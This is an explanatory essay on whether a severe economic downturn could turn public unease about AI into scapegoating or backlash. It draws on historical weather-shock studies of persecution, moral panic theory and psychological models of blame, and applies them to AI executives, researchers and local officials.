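# How economic stress could turn public unease about AI into scapegoating and backlash

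## The argument that hard times would turn people against AI

Some historians, security researchers and commentators think that a severe economic downturn could turn public worries about artificial intelligence (AI) into hostility towards the people who build and promote it. They base this on past cases in which communities attacked groups they already disliked when harvests failed or jobs disappeared.

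1. Economic shocks make persecution of disliked groups more likely. An economic shock is a sudden loss of income across a place or group, such as a failed harvest, a recession or a financial crisis.
2. People linked to AI are such a group, or could become one.
3. Unease about AI is widespread, and much of it concerns people's livelihoods.
4. Modern institutions, such as courts, police forces, welfare payments and elections, do not cancel the effect.

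The argument's conclusion is that a severe downturn would turn unease about AI into scapegoating (punishing people for misfortunes they did not cause) and backlash (organised action against AI or its makers).

Economists have tested the claim about economic shocks against centuries of records. Nobody can yet do the same for the claim about people linked to AI, because public hostility towards them is only a few years old. The argument can also fail at steps the list omits. Even if a recession sends people looking for culprits, they might blame immigrants, bankers or the government rather than AI engineers.

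Whether anger over AI counts as scapegoating also depends on what caused the downturn. If AI itself threw millions out of work, much of the anger at the companies that sold it would not be scapegoating, because they had helped cause the job losses. If a banking crisis caused the slump and people punished AI workers anyway, that would be scapegoating. A country with strong institutions might see very little scapegoating but a good deal of backlash, because courts and police can protect people from a mob, while elections give angry voters a lawful way to restrict AI.

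### Unease, opposition, backlash, scapegoating and violence

Unease is worry or dislike that people report, whether or not they act on it. For example, 46 per cent of voters viewed AI negatively in an NBC News poll of March 2026, while 26 per cent viewed it positively (Fortune, 2026). Opposition is a stated view about what should happen, such as that the council should refuse a data centre (a building full of computers that run AI and other online services).

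Backlash begins when people organise, through protests, votes, boycotts, lawsuits or restrictive laws. Another Fortune article (2026) described how residents of a town of 12,000 near St. Louis voted local politicians out, alongside disputes over data centres elsewhere in the United States. Unease, opposition and backlash of this kind are normal politics, and the people involved may well be right.

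Scapegoating means blaming and punishing a person or group for a misfortune they did not cause, or far beyond their share in causing it. For example, a town's factory might close for lack of orders, and neighbours might then hound a programmer's family out of the area because "AI took the jobs". The punishment need not be violent; it can be dismissal, expulsion or shunning. Violence means physical attack, whatever the motive, such as when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026.

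In *What history can teach us about AI backlash*, Wyler (2026) repeats a Swiss newspaper's figure that nearly 30 per cent of knowledge workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe are sabotaging their employers' AI plans. These workers are acting on their unease, but nobody seems to have organised them.

Tens of millions of people dislike AI, but only a handful have attacked anyone over it. If unease doubled, the number of attackers might double or might not change at all, because opinion polls don't measure whatever sets those few apart. Many people also oppose AI for reasons that have little to do with the economy, such as privacy or data centres' water use, and would hold the same view in a boom.

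Backlash may even take the place of violence, because a resident who can vote down a data centre has less reason to firebomb it. This depends on whether people believe they have redress, meaning legitimate ways to get a harm stopped or compensated, such as courts, elections, unions, regulators and benefits. A large, noisy backlash could involve very little violence if people believe these routes are open, but even a small movement could be dangerous if they believe the routes are closed.

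### How researchers measure the effect of hard times

The claim that economic shocks raise the risk of persecution rests on statistical studies whose results are easy to misread. In an invented example, 100 towns each have a disliked minority, and records cover every attack on those minorities over 12 years, or 1,200 "town-years". In 1,000 of those town-years the summer was ordinary, and an attack happened in 20 of them. In the other 200 the summer was unusually cold and the crops did badly, and an attack happened in 6 of them.

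The baseline rate is how often an event happens in ordinary times, here 20 in 1,000, or 2 per cent. After a cold summer the rate was 6 in 200, or 3 per cent. The risk therefore rose by one percentage point, or by half in relative terms. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first makes the change sound trivial and the second makes it sound alarming, and both leave out the fact that 97 of every 100 cold summers passed without an attack.

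If those 200 cold summers had been ordinary, about 4 of them would have seen an attack rather than 6. The cold therefore accounts for about 2 of the 26 attacks on record, which shows that hard times can raise a risk by half and still explain only a small share of the cases.

Researchers usually define "unusually cold" in standard deviations, which measure how far a quantity typically strays from its average. If summers in these towns average 15°C with a standard deviation of a third of a degree, a summer one standard deviation colder than average is about 14.7°C. If summer temperatures follow a bell curve, roughly one year in six is at least that cold, which is why 200 of the 1,200 town-years count as cold.

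So a shock of one standard deviation is a moderately bad year of the kind people live through repeatedly. A depression would be a much larger shock, and the records contain few of those, so nobody can be sure that the risk keeps rising at the same rate as shocks get larger. This is a problem for an argument about a severe downturn.

The invented record is an example of panel data, or repeated observations of the same places over time. A snapshot of many places at one moment can mislead. If the northern towns had both colder summers and an older tradition of intolerance, a snapshot would show more attacks in colder places, and a careless reader would blame the cold.

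With a panel, researchers can compare each town with itself in warmer years, which removes the effect of anything permanent about the town, even if nobody recorded it. They can also compare it with other towns in the same year, which rules out events that struck everywhere at once, such as a plague. Dell, Jones and Olken (2014) give these comparisons as the main reason to trust panel research over snapshots in their survey of the field, *What Do We Learn from the Weather*.

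Anderson, Johnson and Koyama, in *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, built a panel of 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800. Growing seasons one standard deviation colder (about a third of a degree) raised the chance that a city would persecute its Jewish community in the next five years from about 2 per cent to between 3 and 3.5 per cent.

Poverty and violence may go together without the poverty causing the violence. Miguel (2005), in *Poverty and Witch Killing*, a study of murders in rural Tanzania, points to two ways this can happen. Bad local government may both hold back the economy and let crime flourish, and violence may itself make a place poorer. Simply comparing poor years with good ones would mix these effects with any effect of poverty on violence, which is why the study uses the weather to examine the effect of income.

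Weather offers a way around the problem. In a farming society, a cold or dry season cuts what people earn, and prejudice doesn't cause bad weather. Towns have bad years almost at random. If attacks cluster after those years, neither long-standing hatred nor bad government can explain the timing.

The method can show that bad weather raises the risk of violence, but to conclude that lost income raises it, a researcher must assume that weather affects violence only through income. A flood, however, might also block roads and keep the police away. Mellon, in *Rain, rain, go away*, reviewed 289 studies and counted 194 potential violations of that assumption.

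Miguel had no year-by-year figures for household income, so he measured the effect of extreme rainfall on the killings directly, which supports a safer but narrower claim. In a country where few people farm, a cold summer barely affects most households' incomes, so the method cannot show what a recession does to an economy of offices and warehouses. Evidence on the effects of recessions has to come from comparisons that are easier to dispute.

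### Who has made the argument

The part of the argument about economic shocks comes from economists and economic historians who were not writing about AI. Their results also count against the idea that modern institutions make no difference. Anderson and colleagues found that cold weather had the strongest effect where states were weak. They also reported, in a summary of their earlier work on expulsions for the economics research site VoxEU, that weather had no discernible effect after 1600. Anyone who applies the medieval figures to a modern democracy therefore has to explain why a protection that had appeared by the seventeenth century would fail now.

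Joachim Voth, an economic historian at Zurich who studied the English farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in 1830, is sceptical that AI will cause similar unrest. As Wyler reports, he thinks such unrest requires heavy job losses among people with common interests, at the same time and in the same place. The labourers of 1830 had the same skills and often the same employers, whereas the people whose jobs AI threatens range from graphic designers to lawyers. Voth also sees no large-scale job losses so far. His argument seems strong against the prospect of riots. It is weaker against a backlash at the polls, since voters don't need to share a workplace, and it hardly applies to lone attackers.

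Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada who researches terrorism, argues that AI creates "structural conditions" that have historically accompanied the start of political violence, as quoted in Futurism. His argument rests largely on what he calls the accountability gap, in which an AI system causes harm but nobody can identify a single responsible person. When software refuses a benefits claim, for example, the claimant may find no official who made the decision. The claimant may then direct their anger at whoever is visible, perhaps a chief executive or a councillor who voted for a data centre. This is probably the best reason to think that people linked to AI could become targets, although Veilleux-Lepage cautions that grievance alone does not produce violence.

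He also holds the industry partly responsible. At a July 2026 panel covered by The National (2026), he said that executives who talk about AI as inevitable and all-transforming can feed desperation in people whom extremists might recruit. Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism, makes a similar case for calmer language in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026), but is concerned more with talk of catastrophe than with talk of lost jobs. Analysts at the risk consultancy Stratfor call a backlash inevitable, with violence from at least some of the aggrieved, though they describe the attacks on AI infrastructure up to that point as few and low-level.

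Columnists and bloggers make the boldest versions of this argument. Bean (2026), in *They Think Ai Requires Fascism to Work*, notes that the Nazi vote rose as German unemployment soared and predicts that AI will cause a repeat on a larger scale. One country over four years is thin evidence. The comparison also suggests that AI engineers would not be the victims, since the Nazis did not win power by promising to punish the makers of a technology. If AI causes the hardship Bean predicts, people may well blame somebody else.

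*Artificial Debates*, a political-science blog, comes closer to the claim about people linked to AI. It describes political entrepreneurs, the scholarly term for politicians, preachers or organisers who gain support by giving people someone to blame. The blog predicts that one of them will notice the unease about AI and build a professional movement demanding a ban, partly because radical slogans spread more easily than careful proposals and partly because hardly anyone has argued to the public that AI is worth having. The forecast does not depend on a recession. Wooldridge (2026), in *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever*, likewise expects resentment of AI to reshape world politics more than anything else in the coming years.

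An opinion column in The Blaze, an American conservative outlet, comes closest to making the whole argument in one place. It argues that Americans cannot fight their own downward mobility but feel they can fight the machines and their makers, so AI has become "the perfect scapegoat". The column offers no data, but it does propose a specific mechanism, in which people attack a target they can reach because they cannot get at the real cause of their trouble.

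The AI industry may have made it easier to blame AI for hard times. The Algorithmic Bridge's April 2026 newsletter post *AI Will Be Met With Violence, and Nothing Good Will Come of It* criticizes AI leaders for repeatedly announcing the disruption of white-collar work before anyone has arranged a safe transition. Fortune reports disagreement over how much AI is to blame for the poor job market facing recent graduates, and how much employers use it as an excuse for cuts they would have made anyway. If it is mostly an excuse, company executives have already taught many people to blame AI for a slump it did not cause.

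## What a moral panic is, and whether AI is the subject of one

Critics of public fear about AI often call it a moral panic, meaning a burst of alarm in which people treat a group or thing as a threat to society out of proportion to the harm it does. If they are right, a recession would add hardship to an alarm that already had little basis, which could easily lead to scapegoating. But much of the anger may instead be an ordinary response to a real problem, which a recession might make worse.

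### The Mods and Rockers

*Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), by the sociologist Stanley Cohen, is the classic study of a moral panic. It starts from some scuffles in Clacton, a small resort on England's east coast. Over the cold, wet Easter weekend of 1964, bored young people there threw stones at one another, broke windows and wrecked some beach huts. One boy fired a starting pistol into the air. Police arrested 97 people, and the local authority put the damage at £513, less than a year's take-home pay for one of the young men surveyed after similar trouble at Margate.

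Every national newspaper except *The Times* gave the story a leading place. The *Daily Telegraph* headline was "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups". The papers described affluent gangs who had come from London to attack holidaymakers. Cohen checked these claims and found no organised gangs and little money. Most of the young people at the resorts had come by train or coach, or had hitched. Only about a tenth of the Clacton offenders faced charges involving violence, and one charge was for not paying for an ice cream. An assistant editor of the *Daily Mirror* admitted a few days later that the affair had been "a little over-reported".

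"Mod" and "Rocker" began as names for styles of dress. The coverage turned the people who dressed that way into folk devils, the type of person treated as the villain in a moral panic. After that, riding a scooter or wearing a fur-collared anorak was enough to make someone a suspect.

Officials and prominent residents then looked for remedies. Councillors in one resort voted by about forty to ten to ask the government for forced labour for offenders. In another, a hotel owner called a meeting that drew some 400 people, whose favourite suggestion was to bring back birching. Neither idea became law, but Critcher (2008) notes in *Moral Panic Analysis* that the panic led Parliament to toughen a drugs bill it was already passing and to add a new law on criminal damage.

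Cohen also thought that outrage could make its targets behave worse, which sociologists call amplification. People punish a minor offence harshly, the offenders feel cut off and band together, they offend again, and the next punishment is harsher still. There was some sign of this at the resorts. The division between Mods and Rockers hardened partly because of the publicity, and predictions of trouble at the next Bank Holiday drew crowds hoping to watch. Thirty years later, Cohen called this the weakest part of the book because it relied on a crude idea of how news coverage triggers behaviour. An AI version of the loop would need public hostility to make AI companies behave worse, perhaps by becoming more secretive, and nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

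### Five criteria and three explanations

In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five criteria for recognising a moral panic, which Critcher sets beside Cohen's account:

- **Concern:** people become more worried about the behaviour of some group, as polls, news coverage and lobbying can show.
- **Hostility:** they treat the group as an enemy of respectable society.
- **Consensus:** society, or a sizeable part of it, agrees that the threat is real, serious and the group's fault.
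- **Disproportionality:** the concern is greater than the objective harm would justify.
- **Volatility:** the alarm flares up suddenly and dies down quickly.

Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks this list leaves out two features of a moral panic. The first is its moral side, in which people search their souls about the state of society. The second is that people treat the offence as a symptom of something larger, so they might see a broken deckchair as evidence of national decline.

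Goode and Ben-Yehuda also compared three explanations of where panics come from. In the grassroots explanation, the alarm comes from anxieties that ordinary people already have. Garland suggests Clacton as an example, although the label is debatable because newspapers did so much to create the alarm there.

In the elite-engineered explanation, powerful people stir up an alarm they know to be exaggerated, to distract the public from problems they cannot or will not solve. In 1978, Stuart Hall and colleagues gave a similar explanation of the British alarm over "mugging" in 1972 and 1973. They argued that street robbery had not risen and that the alarm helped to justify a wider law-and-order campaign. The criminologist P. J. Waddington disputed their reading of the robbery figures.

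According to the interest-group explanation, campaigners, professional bodies and officials lead moral panics. In the United States, the abduction and murder of a boy, Adam Walsh, in 1981 strengthened a campaign about missing children. Its supporters said that 1.5 million children vanished every year, and Congress passed two laws on the issue. From 1985, journalists attacked the figures and attention faded. Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought that the most effective panics combine grassroots feeling with this kind of campaigning, and that elites matter less.

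### Two hard cases

Around 1983, American children, and adults in therapy, began to describe secret satanic cults that tortured and sacrificed children. They named relatives, neighbours, day-care staff and prominent local people as members. Conservative Christians and feminist psychotherapists, who agreed on little else, spread the claims. Cohen calls this one of the purest cases of moral panic. The cults appear to have been entirely imaginary, yet Garland noted in 2008 that some people were still in prison because of the scare.

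The concept fits here because investigators could check whether the cults existed, and they found none. But child abuse itself was real and common, and in the same decades British officials ignored or covered up years of serious abuse in children's homes. The public can overreact to an imaginary version of a problem while the authorities neglect the actual abuse.

New York's alarm over electric wires in 1889 is harder to classify. That October, a telegraph lineman named John Feeks touched a live wire and was killed, and his body hung burning above a lunchtime crowd in Manhattan. Newspapers attacked the lighting companies, the mayor ordered dangerous wires removed, and workmen began cutting them down after a court fight. Thomas Edison, whose company sold a rival system with underground cables, publicly blamed the alternating current that his competitors used.

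This episode had concern, hostility, broad agreement and a sudden start. Someone with something to sell also promoted the alarm. But the wires were killing people, and burying the wires was a sensible remedy. A justified alarm can therefore meet four of the five criteria, or come close. Only disproportionality separates the alarm over satanic cults from the alarm over electric wires, so showing that people are worried and angry about AI is not enough to show that they are panicking.

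### Concern, hostility, consensus and volatility over AI

AI probably meets the criterion of concern. Negative views of it already outnumber positive ones in American polling, and a rise in worry, news coverage and lobbying over several years would be further evidence. It would count against this if people who express negative views to pollsters ranked AI far below rents or hospitals and never acted on their concern.

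The evidence for hostility is less clear, because this criterion requires people to be seen as the enemy. Residents who vote down a data centre are opposing a building. Whoever threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home was hostile to a person, but that was one attack. Better evidence of a folk devil would be strangers abusing ordinary AI employees, or landlords refusing to house them. So far most of the anger seems to fall on companies, products and a few famous executives, who can answer back more easily than teenage folk devils such as the Mods could.

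It also matters whether people see the threat as a moral one. *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic* separates moral threats from material ones, meaning physical dangers. Cohen did not count the British alarm over mad cow disease as a moral panic because people argued about it mainly as a technical risk, though he added that this could change if they came to see the risk as a matter of irresponsibility. Fear of losing a job to software is primarily about money. It becomes partly moral when people say that executives are gambling with other people's lives, or that a data centre shows how billionaires get whatever they want. Both kinds of complaint are common, so AI partly fits the definition.

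Of the criteria for a moral panic, AI meets consensus least well. Many people agree that something is wrong, but some worry about lost jobs and others about water use, cheating in schools, surveillance or human extinction. Wealthy companies and many politicians argue in AI's favour. There would be evidence of consensus if newspapers and parties of left and right gave the same diagnosis and blamed the same people. Garland thinks that panics of the 1964 kind have become rarer because the accused now have experts, activists and media of their own. He sees a shift towards culture wars, in which rival groups fight over whose way of life deserves respect. The dispute over AI looks more like a culture war, or an ordinary conflict of interests, than a moral panic.

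Moral panics are volatile, and alarm about AI has lasted for years, which also counts against the label, at least for now. Cohen regards a permanent moral panic as a contradiction in terms, because panics subside. Alarm about AI became loud in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and in 2026 voters were still removing local politicians from office in fights over data centres. If concern falls sharply over the next year or two with no change in what AI does, that would be evidence that there had been a panic after all.

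### Who decides what is proportionate?

Disproportionality is easiest to judge when somebody can count the thing people fear. In an example Cohen invented, checks show that about 200 asylum seekers a year make false claims, so a newspaper that says bogus refugees are flooding the country is exaggerating. A similar check showed that the missing-children campaign also exaggerated.

Researchers can check some claims about AI in the same way. They can measure how much water a data centre uses, or compare employment in jobs that AI can do with employment in other jobs. Forecasts of mass job loss are harder to check, but people can score them later if the forecaster gives a number and a date. Claims about catastrophe are the hardest to check, because nobody can count events that have not happened and might happen only once.

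Critics of the concept go further and say that "disproportionate" just means that the sociologist disagrees. Simon Watney, writing about AIDS, argued that analysts measure public reaction only against their own picture of the problem. Garland more usefully separates questions of fact from moral judgements. Evidence can often settle how large a problem is, but reasonable people will differ on how wrong something is or how much risk people ought to accept. An economist can estimate how many translators will lose work to AI, but how angry translators should be about it is a moral judgement.

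The AI case also differs from a standard moral panic because some of the accused have helped to raise the alarm instead of saying that the danger is exaggerated. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. AI executives have also forecast heavy losses of office jobs.

Their warnings deserve some weight, because they know the technology well and companies do not usually advertise the dangers of what they sell. But they may also gain from the warnings, which can make their products sound powerful and might lead to strict rules that keep out smaller competitors. They may also be sincere but mistaken, and their testimony alone is not enough to tell which of these is true.

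Whether a danger is real is a separate question from whether people are reasonable to fear it. Suppose engineers tell a town that the dam above it has a one-in-twenty chance of bursting within ten years. The residents protest, the council reinforces the dam at great expense, and it never bursts. This doesn't show that anybody panicked, since 19 in 20 such dams would have held anyway. Now suppose the engineers had invented the figure to win a bigger budget. The alarm would have been out of proportion to the danger, but the residents would still have reasoned well from what they had been told. If AI executives have exaggerated the danger, they are mostly at fault, and it is wrong to call the public hysterical.

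People can also react unreasonably to a reasonable fear. Those who use the word "panic" often don't distinguish the fear from the reaction, so they treat a petition and a firebombing as stages of the same irrational response.

For these reasons, nobody can say that alarm about AI as a whole is disproportionate. Particular claims can be disproportionate, though, so this criterion is most useful when applied to one claim at a time.

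### AI as the latest technopanic

Some writers think the pattern is familiar enough to make such caution unnecessary. They call moral panics about new technologies "technopanics". Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours light regulation, has long warned that technopanics lead governments to restrict inventions before anyone knows what they will do. The description of *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast from the Washington think tank ITIF, attributes past alarms about books, bicycles and video games to "generations of fear mongers".

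The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has argued in most detail that AI is the subject of a moral panic. In her Techdirt reviews of 2023 and 2024, she describes a top-down campaign in which wealthy donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, gave hundreds of millions of dollars to groups that warn of human extinction. The groups wrote open letters, the press competed for the most frightening headline, and lawmakers responded. Weiss-Blatt points to the European Union's AI Act, whose lead author later said that it may have set the bar too high, and to a California safety bill that the governor vetoed. She concludes that the panic peaked in 2024 and then subsided.

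Weiss-Blatt's account explains much of how talk of extinction reached parliaments so quickly. It fits the interest-group explanation better than the elite-engineered one, since the donors seem to believe what they pay others to say. But the funding does not show that the warnings are false, just as Edison's motives did not make the wires safe. Weiss-Blatt also notes that the funding did not go to nearer concerns such as AI's effects on the labour market, so it can't explain why people fear for their jobs, the fear that matters most in a downturn. At least among the public, the alarm also did not fade after 2024 the way her review suggested.

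People who call fear of AI a technopanic can also create folk devils. In a Techdirt review of 2024, Weiss-Blatt compares people who fear AI to a doomsday cult and writes that it takes only "one brainwashed individual" to cross the line into violence. The concern about violence is fair, but the passage describes a large and varied group by its most extreme members and presents the whole group as a menace, much as newspapers once did with the Mods.

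*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, by the psychologist Amy Orben (2020), begins with an American paediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. The number of radios in the United States had grown from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million in 1940. Few parents today would worry about a child who listened to radio plays.

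Orben divides the cycle into four stages. First, society becomes worried about a new technology, often because people assume that technology drives social change and that they can do little to steer it. Second, politicians take up the worry, sometimes for their own gain, and ask scientists for answers. Third, the scientists start almost from scratch, since they have no theory to carry over from the last technology. Fourth, a newer technology arrives before they can give useful advice, and the cycle begins again.

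Orben thinks research is too slow to guide the policies that would make technology serve society. That is an argument for studying new technologies better and faster, whether or not the fears prove justified. People often cite this history for a different purpose, to show that today's fears will look silly too, but her cases mostly concern children's leisure. Radio dramas did not threaten parents' jobs, so the fading of fears about radio is weak evidence about fears of unemployment.

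Lists of past technopanics also leave out most of the alarms that proved right. Warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol do not appear in them, because we now class them as public health. Estimates based on these lists will therefore overstate the chance that the latest alarm is false.

### When "panic" is a way to dismiss a complaint

As Garland points out, "moral panic" is a label that outsiders apply, and it implies that the people concerned have lost their sense of proportion. In the 1970s many criminologists used it to dismiss public worry about crime while recorded crime was rising. Jock Young, who may have been the first to use the phrase in print, later helped to found a school of criminology that aimed to take crime seriously.

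The historian Philip Jenkins had argued for ten years that various menaces were overblown when he began a book to show that child pornography on the internet was another. His research convinced him that the problem was real and that the public had neglected it. Anyone who calls fear of AI a panic should also investigate whether the danger is real.

Cohen never meant "moral panic" to imply that a problem was imaginary, and he was as interested in problems that people ignore as in those they exaggerate. A graphic designer who has lost half her clients to image generators may be wrong about AI in general and still have a justified complaint. If officials respond by telling her that people once panicked about bicycles and radio too, they give her a reason to think that nobody will offer redress.

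Goode defends the concept of moral panic in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, arguing that a panic can build around a slow threat. Some critics had said that American alarm over LSD in the 1960s did not qualify because nobody faced an immediate danger, like people in a burning building. Goode replies that a new drug does not work like a fire. By the same reasoning, alarm about AI could be a moral panic even if the feared harms are years away, but only if the alarm is out of proportion to the threat.

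### What the theory can predict about hard times

If alarm about AI is a moral panic, the theory predicts that it should rise and fall quickly, often leaving laws and agencies behind. Critcher lists the usual reasons panics end: a newer problem displaces the old one, a law seems to deal with it, controls reduce the symptoms, or opponents discredit the people who raised the alarm. After such a panic, AI companies might face restrictions for decades because of a fear that most people had forgotten.

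The theory is much weaker on timing. Cohen names several alarms, including those about computer hackers and cloning, that had some of the ingredients of a moral panic but never became one. He also admits that his first explanations of why panics end were guesswork. Nobody can use his account to predict whether unease about AI will become a panic, or in what year.

The concept of a moral panic is even less useful for understanding the role of the economy. Joel Best, who studied the missing-children campaign, connected it to instability in the economy and in family life during the 1970s. But Britain was growing richer when the Mods and Rockers caused alarm, and part of the complaint against them was that they supposedly had too much money. If both hardship and prosperity can explain a panic, neither is much help in predicting one. The sociologist Paul Rock has made a related criticism, which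 Garland endorses, that analysts often attribute an outcry to background anxieties without showing that the anxieties existed or had any effect. So even if the fear of AI is a moral panic, we can't infer from that whether a recession would make it worse.

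## Scapegoating and deserved blame

The theory of moral panics doesn't predict whom people would blame in a recession. Psychologists and economists have several explanations of how misfortune turns into blame. Some of them expect people to attack the weak, who can't hit back, while others expect people to attack successful groups they already resent. AI executives are rich and well protected, so they have much less to fear if people mainly attack the weak.

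### Anger turned on a weaker target

John Dollard and colleagues at Yale proposed in 1939 that people become aggressive when something blocks their goals. According to EBSCO's reference summary *Frustration-aggression theory*, people who cannot attack the source of their frustration may turn on innocent or powerless groups instead. A cotton farmer ruined by falling prices, for example, might attack a neighbour whom the sheriff won't protect. In 1940 Carl Hovland and Robert Sears tried to test the idea by comparing lynchings with the state of the economy.

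The psychologist Gordon Allport added guilt to the explanation. He thought people shift their own guilt and feelings of inferiority onto a victim, much as the Israelites in the Bible put their sins on a goat and drove it into the desert. *The Scapegoats* (Allport, 1954) quotes the early Christian writer Tertullian, who complained that Romans cried "The Christians to the Lions" both when the Tiber flooded and when the Nile did not.

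The frustration theory has not held up well. Simply Psychology's *Scapegoat Theory In Psychology* notes that frustration more often produces anger, or a readiness to attack, than an actual attack. People act on that readiness only when the situation allows it, for example when the other person cannot retaliate. Later researchers also found that aggression tends to lead to more aggression, rather than relieving the pressure as Dollard's group thought. Most societies contain several weak groups, and the theory doesn't explain why people attack one and leave the others alone.

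### Blaming a group that seems powerful

The psychologist Peter Glick thinks that the choice of scapegoat depends on what people already believe. In his "ideological model", as Rothschild, Landau and colleagues summarise it in *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating* (2012), people facing a widespread misfortune with no obvious cause are attracted to an ideology that names a culprit, because punishing the culprit looks like a solution. People believe the accusation only if they think the group had both the ability and the malice to do the harm, so a group that seems helpless makes a poor scapegoat. The Nazis cited the success of Jews in banking, industry, the media and government as evidence of a conspiracy against Germany.

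Groups that people envy fit this description best. *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, which Glick co-wrote with Fiske and Cuddy, proposes that people see high-status groups as competent and competing groups as cold. People envy groups that seem both competent and cold, and pity those that seem warm but incompetent.

Glick's model depends on how much power people believe a group has, and that power may be imaginary. In the Tanzanian district Miguel studied, villagers killed elderly women as witches. The women were poor and easy to attack, but their neighbours believed they had supernatural powers. The killings therefore fit both Glick's model and the frustration theory, in which the targets are weak.

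After 1989, people in Eastern Europe lived through high inflation and rapid economic change. *Anti-Semitism in Poland and Ukraine* (Bilewicz and Krzeminski, 2010) used survey data to test whether hardship made people more likely to believe in Jewish control, and therefore more willing to discriminate against Jews. It found some support for this in Poland, where that belief partly explained the link between deprivation and discrimination. In Ukraine, it found no link between deprivation and conspiracy beliefs. The overall support is modest, and surveys of this kind cannot prove that hardship produced the beliefs.

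### Guilt and the need for control

Rothschild and colleagues propose two motives an individual may have for blaming someone. People who suspect they share responsibility for a harm can reduce their guilt by blaming someone else, and people who cannot explain a harm can regain a sense of control by finding a culprit.

In their first experiment, 114 people on an American university campus filled in questionnaires. One group read about everyday habits that damage the environment, such as driving instead of walking, and rated how far each applied to them. A second group read that environmental damage came from "unknown sources". A third answered harmless questions about their personalities. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how far oil companies deserved blame and punishment. The average rating was 3.94 among people asked about their personalities, 4.53 among those reminded of their own habits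 and 4.66 among those told the cause was unknown.

The second experiment tested whether people would blame less if they could meet the same need in another way. Sixty-one students read a made-up article about climate change. Some then wrote a few sentences about something in their lives that they completely controlled, and others wrote about what made them decent people. Among students told that nobody knew the cause, those who wrote about control rated the blame due to international corporations at 2.92 on average, compared with 4.37 for those who wrote about being decent people. When the article blamed young Americans like the students, those who wrote about being decent people blamed the corporations less than those who wrote about control.

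The third experiment comes closest to testing Allport's view against Glick's. Researchers asked 64 students about either oil companies or the Amish, a religious community known for avoiding modern technology. Among students who had read that their generation caused climate change, those who could blame oil companies felt less guilty than those who could only blame the Amish (3.17 against 4.25 out of 6) and were less willing to act on the problem (2.74 against 3.57). Rothschild and colleagues conclude that a scapegoat must look capable of causing the harm.

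These experiments were small, with only about ten students per group in the second, and they concerned climate change rather than lost jobs. It may also be wrong to call the result scapegoating, because oil companies do contribute to climate change. A student reminded of her own driving might blame them more because she has thought harder about petrol. The experiments show that guilt and confusion increase blame, but not that the extra blame is unfair.

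### Politicians who supply the blame

The economist Edward Glaeser's *The Political Economy of Hatred* (2004) models politicians who can pay to spread stories that a minority is dangerous, and voters who must decide whether to check those stories. A politician gains from such a story if an opponent's policies would help the minority, because frightened voters will want to deny the minority money and power. Politicians who favour redistributing income therefore have a reason to stir up hatred of rich minorities, and those who oppose redistribution have a reason to stir up hatred of poor ones.

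Glaeser's example is the American South, where the Populist movement proposed in the 1880s to redistribute income, which would have helped the mostly poor Black population. Its opponents spread stories of Black crime to discredit redistribution. Racial demagoguery declined once left-wing Southern politicians had also adopted anti-Black laws, because it no longer gave either side an advantage.

The model also explains why voters believe false stories. Suppose voters think a group has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that politicians would falsely warn about a harmless group 20 per cent of the time. If the group is dangerous, voters always hear a warning. They therefore hear a true warning in 10 per cent of cases and a false one in 18 per cent (20 per cent of the remaining 90). A voter who hears a warning should think it has a 10 in 28 chance of being true, or about 36 per cent.

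A voter benefits from checking the story only if they would lose something by avoiding the group. A shopkeeper who would lose £500 a year by turning its members away would find it worth spending up to about £320 to learn the truth, which is £500 multiplied by the 64 per cent chance that the story is false. Someone who never meets the group loses nothing by avoiding it and so has no reason to check. Knowing the truth would help people vote wisely, but this gives them little incentive because no single vote decides an election. Glaeser concludes that hatred spreads most easily against groups that matter to politics but have little contact with other people.

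Economic hardship isn't a direct factor in this model, and a politician could benefit from hatred even during a boom. A downturn might still raise the stakes by making people argue more about who should pay. The model also assumes that the group is harmless, so it doesn't apply to a politician who accurately says that a company has put people out of work.

### Which people linked to AI would be targets?

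AI executives fit Glick's model closely. They are rich, and some have publicly described their power over other people's livelihoods. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate about half of the junior office jobs in fields such as law and finance, perhaps within five years. People who lose such a job can think his company could have caused the loss without believing a conspiracy theory. They may find it harder to believe that executives mean harm, though greed or indifference might be enough for people to blame them.

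Executives are also convenient targets for politicians who want to tax the rich. The Soufan Center (2026), a research organisation that studies extremism, reports that much anti-AI commentary focuses on wealth being concentrated among a few dozen people. But executives have guards and lawyers, so the frustration theory predicts that angry people will attack someone easier to reach.

AI researchers are also seen as clever, but most of the public couldn't name one. According to Glick's model, they would be in danger mainly if people had first accepted an ideology that portrayed them as a group with bad intentions. On Glaeser's account, few voters would bother to check what a politician said about AI researchers, because most never meet one. The frustration theory implies that researchers are likelier targets than their bosses, since many work on open university campuses.

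Glick's model gives little reason to expect hatred of the local councillors who approve data centres, because few people envy them. The frustration theory fits them better, since they have little protection and their neighbours often know where they live. But a councillor who voted for a data centre may have been wrong to do so, and it could be fair to blame them for its noise or for higher electricity bills, though not for the loss of office jobs across the country.

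Ordinary users are the least likely targets because there are so many of them, and they may be among the people doing the blaming. Bowdoin College's *Rothschild: Moral Outrage Can Be Self-Serving* (2017) describes Americans who were outraged by conditions in the Chinese factories that made iPhones but kept buying them. Similarly, a manager who uses a chatbot for work she once gave to a freelancer may feel better if she gets angry at OpenAI, and may still keep her subscription. If guilt drives much of the anger at AI, polls might show strong hostility while few people join a boycott.

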